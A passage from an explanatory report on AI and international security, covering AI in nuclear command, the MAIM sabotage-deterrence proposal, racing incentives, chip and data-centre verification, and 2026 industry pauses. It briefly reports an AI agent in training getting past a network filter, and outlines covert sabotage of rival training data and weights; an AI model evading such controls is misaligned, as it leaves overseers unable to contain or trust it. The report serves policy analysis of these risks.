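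AI inside a government's own command system could have a similar effect. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive a short list of machine-generated options and trust it over their own judgement. Governments increasingly agree that a human must remain "in the loop" for any nuclear launch, but they have not defined the phrase. According to the Modern War Institute, it is often unclear whether the promise covers software that assesses warnings.

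The Arms Control Association proposes a formal commitment to human control, technical talks on automatic barriers against escalation, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. A country can safely give up those plans if its submarines would survive an attack, but its leaders will be much less willing to wait if they begin to doubt that the submarines are safe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a kind of deterrence aimed at AI projects. They reason that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore try to stop such a project. Since big AI projects are easy to disrupt, they argue, states that understand this would not start one.

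The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), imitates MAD. Its authors describe a ladder of escalating steps:

1. Spies read a rival developer's messages and learn what it is training.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage the training data, the weights or the chips. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
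4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

They believe the superpowers are already in this standoff, but that governments need to make it safer. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to agree not to bury data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences. Burial would make construction take three to five times as long, and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving governments time to agree on how to build more capable AI safely.

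Despite the similar name, MAIM works very differently from MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear development, which aimed to prevent a weapon, not to avenge its use. The penalty is therefore smaller than under MAD. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make the project slower and more expensive.

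Other critics say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at AI research and development that runs without people. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response. But companies are approaching the line gradually. Anthropic, for example, is letting Claude lead a growing share of its research under human supervision.

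Rivals would also have trouble seeing how far a project had progressed. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by filtering radioactive dust from the air, and even then some officials did not believe it. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable signal for superintelligence. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal better data, but it would have to interpret that data under much more pressure.

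Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that better software and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for dangerous AI. If a project needs a million chips today and software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's combined estimate, the same project would need about 10,000 chips after five years. At two kilowatts each, they would draw 20 megawatts instead of 2,000, and the operator could hide or divide them much more easily.

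Hiding and protection could in turn make an early attack more tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a developer secures its computers so well that secret sabotage fails, rivals will have only missiles left to use. A state might then bomb the wrong data centre because it was mistaken about where the dangerous project was. A state that expects to lose its chance to attack also has a reason to act before it is sure.

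Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race for superintelligence. Without agreed steps, they argue, states would have the same fears and fewer ways to signal them. Some object that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and the growth models support them. Their case is strongest while AI depends on a few enormous sites and weakens as that bound on inputs loosens, so MAIM could at best give states more time.

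### Whether to race

If a lead in AI could become decisive, each government has a reason to seek it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a game between two countries and then revise the payoffs. Larger payoffs are better, but the numbers show only the order of preference.

| One country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
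| Race, as revised | 3 | 1 |

With the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign lower payoffs to both countries racing, because haste raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control, and to one racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

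These revisions alone do not defeat the case for racing. On the revised numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for holding back therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If we take the numbers literally for illustration, holding back is the better choice only if racing would raise the chance of a rival race by more than half, for example from 40 per cent to over 60.

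The claim is plausible if the rival is not yet racing. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, note that Washington has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, and that Chinese leaders do not publicly talk as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. But a secret programme could look the same from outside. President Trump has nevertheless said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and statements like that could persuade Beijing to start racing.

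The triple risk in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper is that of being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and expect to win a war. Still, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and add that a race would worsen tension over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of advanced chips.

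Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control of AI, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and an American government would choose to slow down. The belief that AI has no practical limit gives governments their strongest motive to race, and it gives their rivals the strongest motive to stop them.

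### What inspectors can count

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that are hard to hide. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors visited bases, and the two sides exchanged data. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. That September, the Arms Control Association warned of a more dangerous era unless states agreed on new restraints.

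Even at its best, the treaty counted missiles and bombers as a stand-in for destructive power. Some proposals would similarly count chips and data centres as a stand-in for AI, but that count would become unreliable faster.

| What a treaty might limit | How outsiders could check | What weakens the check |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | satellites, visits to bases | mobile launchers |
| Warheads in storage | visits to storage sites | small size, military secrecy |
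| Fissile material | weighing it, watching enrichment plants and reactors | old stocks, secret plants |
| Data centres | satellites, power use, visits | division into small sites |
| AI chips | registers, inspections, devices on the chip | old stocks, smuggling, better software |
| Model weights | no reliable method | perfect copies on ordinary disks |

A limit of 1,550 warheads allowed about as much destruction in its last year as in its first. Under a fixed limit on chips, if software improved 2.5-fold each year, a country could do almost a hundred times as much with the same number of chips after five years. To offset this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would need a new agreement. Software might advance more slowly under a limit, because many past improvements helped only in larger training runs.

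Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences for every sale and inspectors to check where the chips are. Timing a chip's replies to signals from known places could also help to verify its location. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the source of the signal.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, in which each AI chip would carry a sealed extra processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If rival blocs did not trust each other's designs, every instruction might pass through two such processors, one from each bloc. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart randomly selected chips.

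In one example, inspectors test one chip in a thousand. A cheat who tampered with 1,000 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 99 per cent for 5,000 chips and 10 per cent for 100. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a secret data centre but could easily miss a small theft, and a single compromised chip may be enough to copy a model out of the system. Countries could also use stockpiles of older chips without the device.

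Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a warhead, but no one can prove that a deleted AI model has no other copy. Inspection could therefore limit the largest training runs much more reliably than it could remove a capability that already exists.

### Limits by choice

Governments and companies can also stop before a physical limit forces them to. According to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, with results beyond human control. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown.

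Companies had already paused some work because of incidents. Besides its two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a wider pause on training its most capable models and letting them use tools until it had better safeguards.

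By November these pauses had not visibly slowed the industry. OpenAI's researchers relied on agents more in October than in September, and METR found that Anthropic's models were still improving faster than in earlier years. Each company paused for as long as it thought necessary, and no outside body could extend the pauses.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

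Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi, the United States and China had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack, which matters if rivals are considering sabotage. But as announced, neither the accord nor the dialogue limited chips, training runs or the use of AI in nuclear command.
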